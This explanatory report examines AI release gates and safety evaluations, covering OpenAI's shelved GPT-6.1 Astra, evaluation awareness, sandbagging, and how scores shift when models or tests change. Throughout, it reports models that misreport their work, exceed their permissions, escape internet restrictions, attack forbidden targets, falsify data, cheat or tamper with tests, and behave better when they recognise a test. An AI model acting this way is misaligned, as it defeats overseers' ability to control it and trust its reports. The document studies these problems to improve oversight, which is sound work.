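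Before this episode, OpenAI had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block releases. OpenAI promised to treat these problems, along with reliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was an imperfect measure or the judgement of testers. It also promised to:

- add sycophancy evaluations to its release process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
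- sometimes let volunteers try a model before release;
- announce even small updates, with an explanation of their known limitations.

A sycophancy evaluation would address the fault OpenAI missed in April 2025, but not future faults that nobody has thought to measure. OpenAI accepts that its evaluations won't catch everything.

Later records show some of these changes in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of emotional reliance, a topic the company's release process left out in 2025. In these tests, a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model and adapts to its replies, and the score is the share of those replies that comply with OpenAI's policies. GPT-6 Astra scored better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests are better than a count of thumbs-up ratings at detecting the kind of harm GPT-4o could do, but they don't fully measure sycophancy,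 because a model can flatter people without making them dependent on it.

In 2025, OpenAI described publishing system cards for "big new launches". It now also publishes separate safety reports for some updates to existing models. For example, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an October update and includes sections on mental health, hallucination and deception.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

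OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but said on 28 September that the model had not met its standards for safety and alignment. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users about its work.

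Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved in other ways, including showing less "model laziness", a tendency to put in less effort when a task gets difficult. This created a trade-off, because a model that keeps trying may also be more likely to continue without permission. Mint adds that GPT-6.1 Astra was not involved in a separate incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot.

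The reported faults are of the kind that OpenAI promised in 2025 to treat as grounds for blocking a release. OpenAI was also under outside pressure. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* mentions an upcoming Senate hearing on rogue AI agents and a legal attempt by Florida's attorney general to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks. The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI would have shelved the model without this pressure.

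Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI planned to train the underlying model further with reinforcement learning for use in later versions. On 17 November, 50 days after the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the new model's system card by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's main findings. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI gave a similar fault as one of its reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may have been much worse in that model, OpenAI may have objected mainly to its combination with unauthorised actions, or OpenAI may have since lowered its standard. Scores for GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2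 Astra on the same tests would help to distinguish these explanations, but the press accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra give none.

### Why outsiders can't tell whether a rejection was correct

Users may discover that a released model should not have passed the gate, as they did with GPT-4o, but the mistaken rejection of a good model can stay hidden indefinitely because the public never gets to use that model.

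Outsiders can't work out from press reports of a failed test how likely it is that OpenAI was wrong to reject a model, because they don't know what share of its candidates are safe or the error rates of its tests. The test in the earlier example passes 95% of safe candidates and 10% of unsafe ones. If only 10% of candidates are safe, fewer than 1% of its rejections will be mistakes. If half are safe, about 5% will be mistakes, and if 90% are safe, 33% will be.

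OpenAI could make the decision easier to assess by publishing the rejected model's scores beside the incumbent's, with the number of test cases and the margins of error. Outside evaluators could also test the rejected model. They would need to know how many other candidates OpenAI tried before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in order to interpret that later release, because a pass is weaker evidence of safety after earlier failures.

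### Which versions the GPT-6 Astra card covers

Most comparison tables in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card give one result for Astra and one for each older model. System cards would be more useful for studying checkpoint selection if they gave scores for every serious candidate. OpenAI also warns that the older models' results may come from later versions than the ones it originally released, so a score for GPT-5.6 Sol in the Astra card may be for a slightly different model from the one in Sol's own card.

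Some outside groups tested versions of Astra other than the released one. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, had three days with a "near-final, representative" version. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, tested pre-release checkpoints, including a "helpful-only" one that answers requests the public version would refuse. Their results apply to the released model only if later changes made little difference.

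OpenAI also used a helpful-only version in some of its own tests of dangerous capabilities. In one, models had to predict how mutations would affect a human protein. Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35. OpenAI reported the higher score, which was still below its warning threshold of 0.60. Reporting the higher score is cautious here because any resulting error makes the model look more dangerous, which would not be the case in a test of good behaviour.

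OpenAI reports how a few behaviours changed over the course of training. For example, the model's ability to control its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, increased during reinforcement learning. These trends don't show which checkpoints OpenAI considered for release or how it chose between them. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 gives more detail about how the company used its checkpoints.

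Safety results affected which versions OpenAI could use. It required Astra models to pass alignment evaluations before making them widely available within the company as coding agents. After finding that GPT-6.2's resistance to jailbreaks had declined, OpenAI also adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests. If it then tested the adjusted models on the same jailbreak prompts, that would be adaptive reuse.

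Testing intermediate checkpoints can also expose flaws in an evaluation. In one test, models had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without knowing that exactly one would. Some intermediate checkpoints worked this out from the name of a setting in the test environment, which included "single_true". OpenAI retired the test partly because of this.

### How much uncertainty the card reports

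OpenAI gives 95% intervals for its tests on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so the tests are partly held out. OpenAI also notes that a decline on one image test was not statistically significant. Many other results are percentages without an interval.

One important comparison includes enough information to calculate the uncertainty. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had each model produce the next turn. A monitoring model then looked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 73 cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for Astra, a fall of 53%. If the flags are independent, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is

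$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{34} + \frac{1}{73}} \approx 0.21$$

which gives a 95% interval for the fall of about 30% to 69%. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for Astra's better result on this test, but the size of the improvement is much less certain than the single figure suggests.

The test setup can also change the size of an improvement. In a set of simulated workplace tasks, Sol caused unwanted outcomes in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%, an improvement of about 15 percentage points. When the models also received rules about when to ask the user for confirmation, as they do by default in normal use, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%, an improvement of 5 points.

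### Two tests that ranked the models differently

A larger disagreement is over whether Astra stays within its authority. OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking exercises and planted an easier target outside the assigned task. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports similar rates, 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra, to support its claim that Astra is the company's most aligned model.

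In another simulation, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave models a difficult security exercise after earlier attempts had failed, with internet access that appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, for example by offering them malicious code. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked them in 2 of 500 runs. Mint reports that the institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make such attacks.

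The two tests therefore ranked the models in opposite orders, although both were about attacking targets outside the assigned task. A gate would have favoured Astra if it used only OpenAI's test, and Sol if it used only the institute's. Running either test more often would not have resolved the disagreement. OpenAI warns that its test, which used only two planted targets, provides limited evidence about other situations.

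### How often models recognise a test

In many runs of the institute's simulation, Astra's chain of thought included reasoning about whether the environment was simulated, which makes the result harder to interpret. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, it may be less dangerous than its score suggests. But the institute notes that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their authority.

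Researchers usually measure this recognition, called evaluation awareness, by looking for statements about being tested in the chain of thought. The rate varies widely with the test and the model:

| Test | Model | Runs in which the model expressed awareness of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Replayed coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's tests, second-highest reasoning setting listed | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
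| Apollo's tests, same setting | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, highest reasoning setting | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

The original coding conversations, which came from a mixture of models, had a rate of 0.76%. The replays were fairly realistic by another measure. A judge model shown an original and a replay by Astra side by side mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation.

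These rates don't include cases where a model recognizes an evaluation without saying so. This is a growing problem, because Astra can control its chain of thought better than Sol could and can do more without one. The passages that thezvi quotes also report more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

### How far recognition changes the scores

OpenAI checked whether recognizing the tests explained Astra's better result on the coding tasks by removing every task on which either model showed signs of recognition. On the remaining tasks, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% on the full set. Openly expressed recognition therefore explains little of the improvement, but the check can't rule out recognition that the models didn't express.

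In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (95% Wilson interval about 0.11–0.27%) and Sol in 36 of 100 (about 27–46%), so sampling error can't explain the difference. Yet Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because the model recognised tests so often and Apollo had so little time.

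A small experiment on two Anthropic models measured the effect more directly. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave the models a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour:

| Model | Took the shortcut without the sentence | Took it with the sentence |
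|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Adding the sentence doubled the newer model's apparent improvement over its immediate predecessor, from 23 points to 46. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one type of cue, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Being told about a test may also affect a model differently than working it out.

### What recognition does to a gate

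Suppose a model recognises a share $w$ of the prompts in an evaluation set. If it fails on a share $u$ of the prompts that it doesn't recognise and a share $c$ of those that it does, its observed failure rate is

$$(1-w)\,u + w\,c$$

Suppose also that the company's incumbent and candidate both give harmful help on 5% of requests in real use, but never when they recognise a test. If the incumbent recognises 10% of the 400 prompts as tests and the candidate recognises half, the incumbent will fail on about 18 and the candidate on about 10. The candidate will look much safer, although the two are equally safe in real use. Even if the candidate's failure rate in real use were 8%, it would fail on only about 16 prompts and pass the gate.

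Adding prompts would not correct this, and repeated selection could make it worse by favouring candidates that recognise more tests.

The same reasoning applies to unchanged scores. If GPT-6.2 Astra recognises more tests than GPT-6 Astra and behaves better when it does, equal scores would mean that it behaves worse in the tests it doesn't recognise. The blogger thezvi also reads the similar scores as a sign of lost ground, though partly because models are becoming capable of more dangerous things. The size of any such effect is unknown, and recognition can also worsen scores if a model acts recklessly because it thinks nothing is real.

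Tests of dangerous capabilities have a related weakness, since a model can appear safe by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra could sandbag undetected when told to, but this does not show that it does so unprompted. Because some of its biology results were weak, thezvi suspects that the model was sandbagging. However, one outside group found large improvements in biology and another found a mixture of gains and losses, and differences between the tests could explain that pattern as well as sandbagging could.

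A large fall in visible misbehaviour can be ambiguous. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more than any other public model it had tested. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR found the obviousness of the cheating somewhat reassuring and said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection.

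A developer could check for this by testing the incumbent and the candidate with and without a sentence like the one peralice used. If the sentence improves the candidate's behaviour much more than the incumbent's, the ordinary comparison between them probably overstates the gain in safety. If it has little effect on either, the result is only weakly reassuring, because both models may already have recognised the test.

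## When the model or the evaluation set changes

A safety score describes one system, tested on prompts from one source and graded in one way. Developers change all of these over a series of checkpoints. An earlier result can still be useful, but only if the developer can limit or measure the effect of those changes.

### What has to stay the same

The bounds on a score limit the gap between the observed failure rate $\hat{R}$ and the true rate $R$ of the system that took the test. If the system or the test changes, the developer needs to know a different rate, $R'$:

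$$|\hat{R} - R'| \le |\hat{R} - R| + |R - R'|$$

Testing more prompts reduces the first term on the right but not the second.

| What changes | Effect on the earlier score or bound |
|---|---|
| Weights | The bound no longer applies, because even brief extra training can change many answers |
| System prompt | The score covers only the old instructions, and the same weights may refuse more or less under new ones |
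| Tools | The model may be able to do harm that the old prompts gave it no chance to do, so even a rerun can miss the new risk |
| Sampling settings | The score describes answers produced with the old amount of randomness and reasoning |
| Safeguards | The failure rate of the whole system changes, although the model's own rate does not |
| Grader | The score can change although every answer is the same |
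| How prompts are drawn | The bound holds only for the old mix of requests |

Safeguards can have a large effect on a safety score. Suppose a model gives harmful help on 5% of requests, and a filter blocks 90% of those answers. The filtered system fails on 0.5% of requests. If the company later switches the filter off for some customers, their system will fail ten times as often as the rate measured with the filter on.

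Changing the grader can lower the measured failure rate even when the model's answers are no safer. If 5% of answers are harmful, a grader that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will give a failure rate of about 5.5%, while one that catches 70% and wrongly flags 0.5% will give about 4.0%.

A change in the mix of prompts is easier to handle if the company has kept separate results for each kind of prompt. Suppose a model fails on 2% of direct prompts and 20% of disguised ones. If one prompt in ten is disguised, its overall failure rate is 3.8%. If that share rises to three in ten, the company can calculate the new rate, 7.4%, without running the model again. This assumes that the prompts within each kind haven't changed.

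An agent can also change without any action by the developer. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's stored memories, skills and tools as part of the system, alongside its weights. In the paper's example, a coding agent finds a way around a permission check, saves it as a reusable skill and applies it in later work. An evaluation run before the agent saved the skill would not cover this behaviour, even though the weights are identical.

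A developer can sometimes put an upper bound on the effect of a change without grading any answers. Suppose the company shortens its system prompt, then runs the old and new versions on 1,000 fresh prompts with randomness switched off. If every pair of answers is identical, the change affects at most 0.3% of requests, with 95% confidence. The incumbent's failure rate was between 3.3% and 7.6%, also with 95% confidence, so the new rate is between 3.0% and 7.9%. Confidence in the new range is at least 90%, because it depends on both 95% statements being true.

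This works only for changes that leave nearly all answers unchanged. It can also miss a change that affects very rare requests. After further training, most answers will differ at least in wording, so the company will have to test the model again.

### Testing a version, an update and a lineage

Gong and colleagues distinguish several things that a developer might test. The simplest is one version of a system. Testing an update means comparing the versions before and after it:

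$$\Delta r = r(S_{t+1}; J, E) - r(S_t; J, E)$$

Here $r$ is the measured risk, $S_t$ and $S_{t+1}$ are the two versions, $J$ is the evaluator, and $E$ is the environment in which the versions run. $J$ and $E$ must be the same for both versions. For the company's candidate, $\Delta r$ is −1 percentage point.

Each update in a series can pass such a test while small losses accumulate, as in bio-creep. Gong and colleagues therefore also recommend following the system over time and recording its highest risk, how long any unsafe behaviour lasted and whether a repaired fault came back. They warn against counting incidents without accounting for how much the system is used. If an agent causes 5 incidents in 1,000 tasks and its successor causes 10 in 4,000, the rate has halved even though the count has doubled.

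A model's lineage includes every system that descends from it through further training, merged weights or training on its output. If a company trains a smaller model on its assistant's answers and later finds a fault in the assistant, restoring an older version of the assistant won't repair the smaller model. The company needs a record that shows which systems descend from which and separates descendants that passed a test for the fault from those that nobody has tested. If two descendants share a fault, they may have inherited it or learned it from the same outside data.

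If the company writes a test in round 20 and the incumbent fails it, the fault may date from round 1. The company can run the test on saved checkpoints to find out when the fault first appeared. If the fault persists once it appears, a binary search can find the round by testing about five of 20 checkpoints.

Even then, the timing doesn't prove that a particular update caused the fault. To find the cause, Gong and colleagues propose running two copies from the same starting point, updating only one, and judging both with the same outside evaluator. To check whether a bad input has had a lasting effect, they suggest letting the system learn from it, removing the input, and testing the system before any repair.

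They also offer a way to measure whether the selection rule itself makes matters worse:

$$\Delta_{\text{sel}} = \sum_k p_k r_k - \sum_k q_k r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the risk of candidate $k$, $q_k$ is its share among the proposals, and $p_k$ is its share after selection. Suppose two candidates take harmful actions in 10% and 30% of cases. Choosing at random gives an average of 20%. A rule that always chooses the second adds 10 percentage points. A developer can calculate this only by keeping the rejected candidates and testing them in the same way as the accepted ones.

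In November 2026, Anthropic judged one model version differently from its lineage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary set of rules on catastrophic risks, has a threshold for AI research that doubles the pace of AI progress. The company can meet this threshold by observing such a doubling or by expecting one. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it didn't think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. In a filing the next day, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), it said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

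Developers also use evidence about earlier models to assess later ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives experience with earlier models as one of four reasons for thinking that current models are very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has detected. This evidence is reliable only to the extent that the new models resemble the old ones, and Anthropic lists possible sudden changes with scale as a limitation of its assessment.

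A change to the training method can affect every later model in a lineage. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is assessing significant algorithmic advances before using them in training, to check whether they are safe and whether people can still monitor the resulting models. This could catch a problem before any checkpoint has it, but the company would still have to test the checkpoints.

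### When the rules require a new assessment

The current version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter for the most advanced models. These three mainly concern severe, large-scale harm. In the United States, the FDA finalised guidance in December 2024 on predetermined change control plans, which let manufacturers of medical software get future updates approved in advance.

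| Rules | What triggers a new assessment | What earlier evidence can count | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Public release of a model significantly more capable than all those already analysed, or an internal model with significantly greater risks | One analysis can cover several similar models, if Anthropic justifies grouping them | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
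| OpenAI's framework | A new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold without adequate safeguards already in place | Existing reports on capabilities and safeguards, while they still reasonably apply | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| EU Code of Practice | A change that seriously undermines the developer's reasons for accepting the model's risks | Results for a reference model, if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office |
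| FDA guidance | A significant change outside the approved plan | The approved plan, although each update must pass the tests in it | The FDA approves the plan, and the manufacturer applies it |

Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so it may be using the model before the analysis appears. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve a report if a major reason for going ahead is that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

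Anthropic compares a public release with every model whose risks it has already analysed, not just the latest one. Several small capability gains that go unanalysed therefore add up until the total is large enough to require an analysis.

Frequent testing can also reduce the quality of evaluations. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that it once missed a three-month evaluation deadline by three days because its teams were improving their methods for bringing out a model's full abilities. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. With a longer interval, more checkpoints depend on old results.

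Both companies' rules for when to test again depend heavily on gains in capability. An update like GPT-4o's, which made the chat assistant more sycophantic but no more capable, might not trigger a retest under either. A developer therefore needs a separate rule for ordinary safety tests, and the simplest is to repeat them whenever the weights change.

The EU Code deals most directly with models similar to one already assessed, called the reference model. A developer can skip independent outside evaluation if the new model creates no materially different risks, does no worse than the reference model on lightweight tests, and has no other known difference that would materially raise the risk. It is hard to show that a model does no worse. If two models are equally safe and get different results on 2% of prompts, the developer would need to test both on the same 1,200 or so prompts for an 80%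 chance of ruling out a 1-point decline with 95% confidence. With 400 prompts, finding no significant difference would be weak evidence that the models are equally safe.

The FDA's approach is the closest to a gate with thresholds fixed beforehand. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will make and test them, and what their effects might be. This suits a diagnostic tool with a narrow purpose, but it would be harder for a language model, because training meant to change one behaviour can change others that nobody anticipated.

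Gong and colleagues argue that whoever proposes an update should not have the authority to approve it. For changes to the evaluator, they want even stronger separation, with approval from an authority that the update can't modify or replace. Under their own rules, Anthropic and OpenAI each make the decision internally, although Anthropic's rules also require outside review of some risk reports.

### Why developers replace evaluation sets

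Developers replace a set when it becomes too easy. If the incumbent fails on 0.5% of requests, it will fail on about two of the 400 prompts, and a candidate that fails half as often will fail on about one, which is too small a difference to tell them apart.

Prompts can also leak into training data. Suppose a fifth of the 400 prompts have leaked and the model never fails on those. If it still fails on 5% of other requests, its measured failure rate will drop from 5% to 4%, the same apparent improvement as the company's candidate showed.

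Some prompts are faulty. If a mistake in the grading rules makes every model fail 12 of the 400 prompts, a model that fails 2% of the others will have a measured failure rate of 4.9%. A successor that fails 1% of the others will have a measured rate of 4.0%, so halving the real failure rate lowers the measured rate by only about a fifth.

Finally, models develop new ways to fail. Gong and colleagues describe a coding agent that learns to alter the software that tests its work rather than bypass a permission check directly. A test that checks only for permission violations would miss this, however often the developer ran it.

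During the first year of its policy, Anthropic replaced an evaluation of its models' ability to work autonomously. It believed the new tasks were a stronger test, although one reading of the policy would have required amending it first. A stronger test may well be worth adopting, but after the switch, a change in the score can come from the test as well as from the model.

### Linking old scores to new ones

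Suppose the company has tested model A and its successor, model B, and has then adopted a harder evaluation set:

| | Failure rate on the old set | Failure rate on the new set |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8% | Not tested |
| Model B | 5% | 9% |

Model B is the same model in both columns, so it hasn't become less safe. The company needs to run model A on the new set before it can tell whether B is safer or less safe than A, because B's 9% comes from the new set and A's 8% from the old one.

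If A fails on 14% of the new prompts, B's 9% failure rate is 5 points better. With 400 prompts, that gap would be about 2.2 standard errors, even without pairing the two models' results by prompt. If A also fails on 9%, the new set shows no improvement. If A fails on only 6%, B may be worse than A at handling whatever the new prompts test, despite its better score on the old ones.

The company might try to avoid the extra test by scaling A's old score by the same factor as B's. This gives $8\% \times 9/5 = 14.4\%$, but it assumes that the new prompts are harder to the same degree for both models. Running several earlier models on both sets would show whether such a conversion works.

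*Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves, suggests either retesting earlier versions on the extended set or comparing all versions on an "anchor" subset that stays the same. With an anchor subset, the company doesn't have to rerun old models. But if only 100 of the 400 prompts are anchors, the margin of error for a 5% failure rate doubles, from about ±2.1 points to ±4.3. The company has also reused the anchors more than the other prompts, and results on them can't show how earlier models would handle a new type of failure.

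To retest earlier models, the company has to keep their system prompts, tools, sampling settings and safeguards as well as their weights. Otherwise, it will be testing different systems.

The way the company chooses new prompts can also bias the comparison. Suppose A and B each fail on 400 of 4,000 possible prompts, and 200 of those prompts are the same. If the company builds its new set from the 400 prompts B failed on, B will fail on all of them and A on half. A will look twice as safe although the two are equally safe. Collecting prompts that the current model fails on is a natural way to make a test harder, so this bias could easily hide real progress. The company could avoid it by choosing prompts without looking at either model's answers.

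A change of grader is simpler to handle because the company can regrade saved answers without running the old model. Suppose the incumbent scored 5% with the old grader and a candidate scores 4% with the new one. If the new grader gives the incumbent's saved answers 3.5%, the candidate is half a point worse, not 1 point better. Gong and colleagues recommend this kind of rescoring to separate changes in the evaluator from changes in the system.

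Rescoring doesn't show which grader is right. Zhou and colleagues point out that a system that judged changes to its own verifier could learn to satisfy its own standard without improving. They therefore have an independent evaluator judge those changes, using tasks and scoring rules that the system can't read, train on or modify. For a safety gate, the company could ask people to label a sample of the answers on which the two graders disagree.

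A fresh evaluation set removes the effects of earlier adaptive reuse, but it doesn't restore an error budget that covers the whole series. If the company has used 4 percentage points of a 5% budget, it still has only 1 left, because new prompts don't undo the risk it took in earlier decisions.

### METR's revised time horizons

METR's time horizon is a measure of capability, not safety, but its revisions show why linking matters. It is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR moved to a larger set of tasks and gave new values for earlier models:

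| Model | Horizon on the earlier tasks | Horizon in Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's before the revision and 1.5 times afterwards. Comparing GPT-5's old value with Claude Opus 4.5's new one would have given a ratio of 2.3. No single factor could have converted the old values to the new ones, because GPT-5's value rose by 56% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR's margins of error are wide, so some of the difference between these increases may be noise.

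In March 2026, METR corrected its calculations, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% correction would reduce a horizon of 320 minutes to 256. If the correction affects recent models most, a chart that mixes corrected and uncorrected values will show the wrong rate of progress. Such errors are easier to correct for than a change of tasks, because an evaluator that has kept the results for every task can recalculate old values without running the models again.

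The same problem affects safety scores from Petri, the audit tool that Anthropic used in its experiments with automated researchers. Its second version, released in January 2026, added measures to stop models from recognising that they are in a test, as well as more scenarios. The same model could therefore get a worse score on the second version because it no longer recognises the test.
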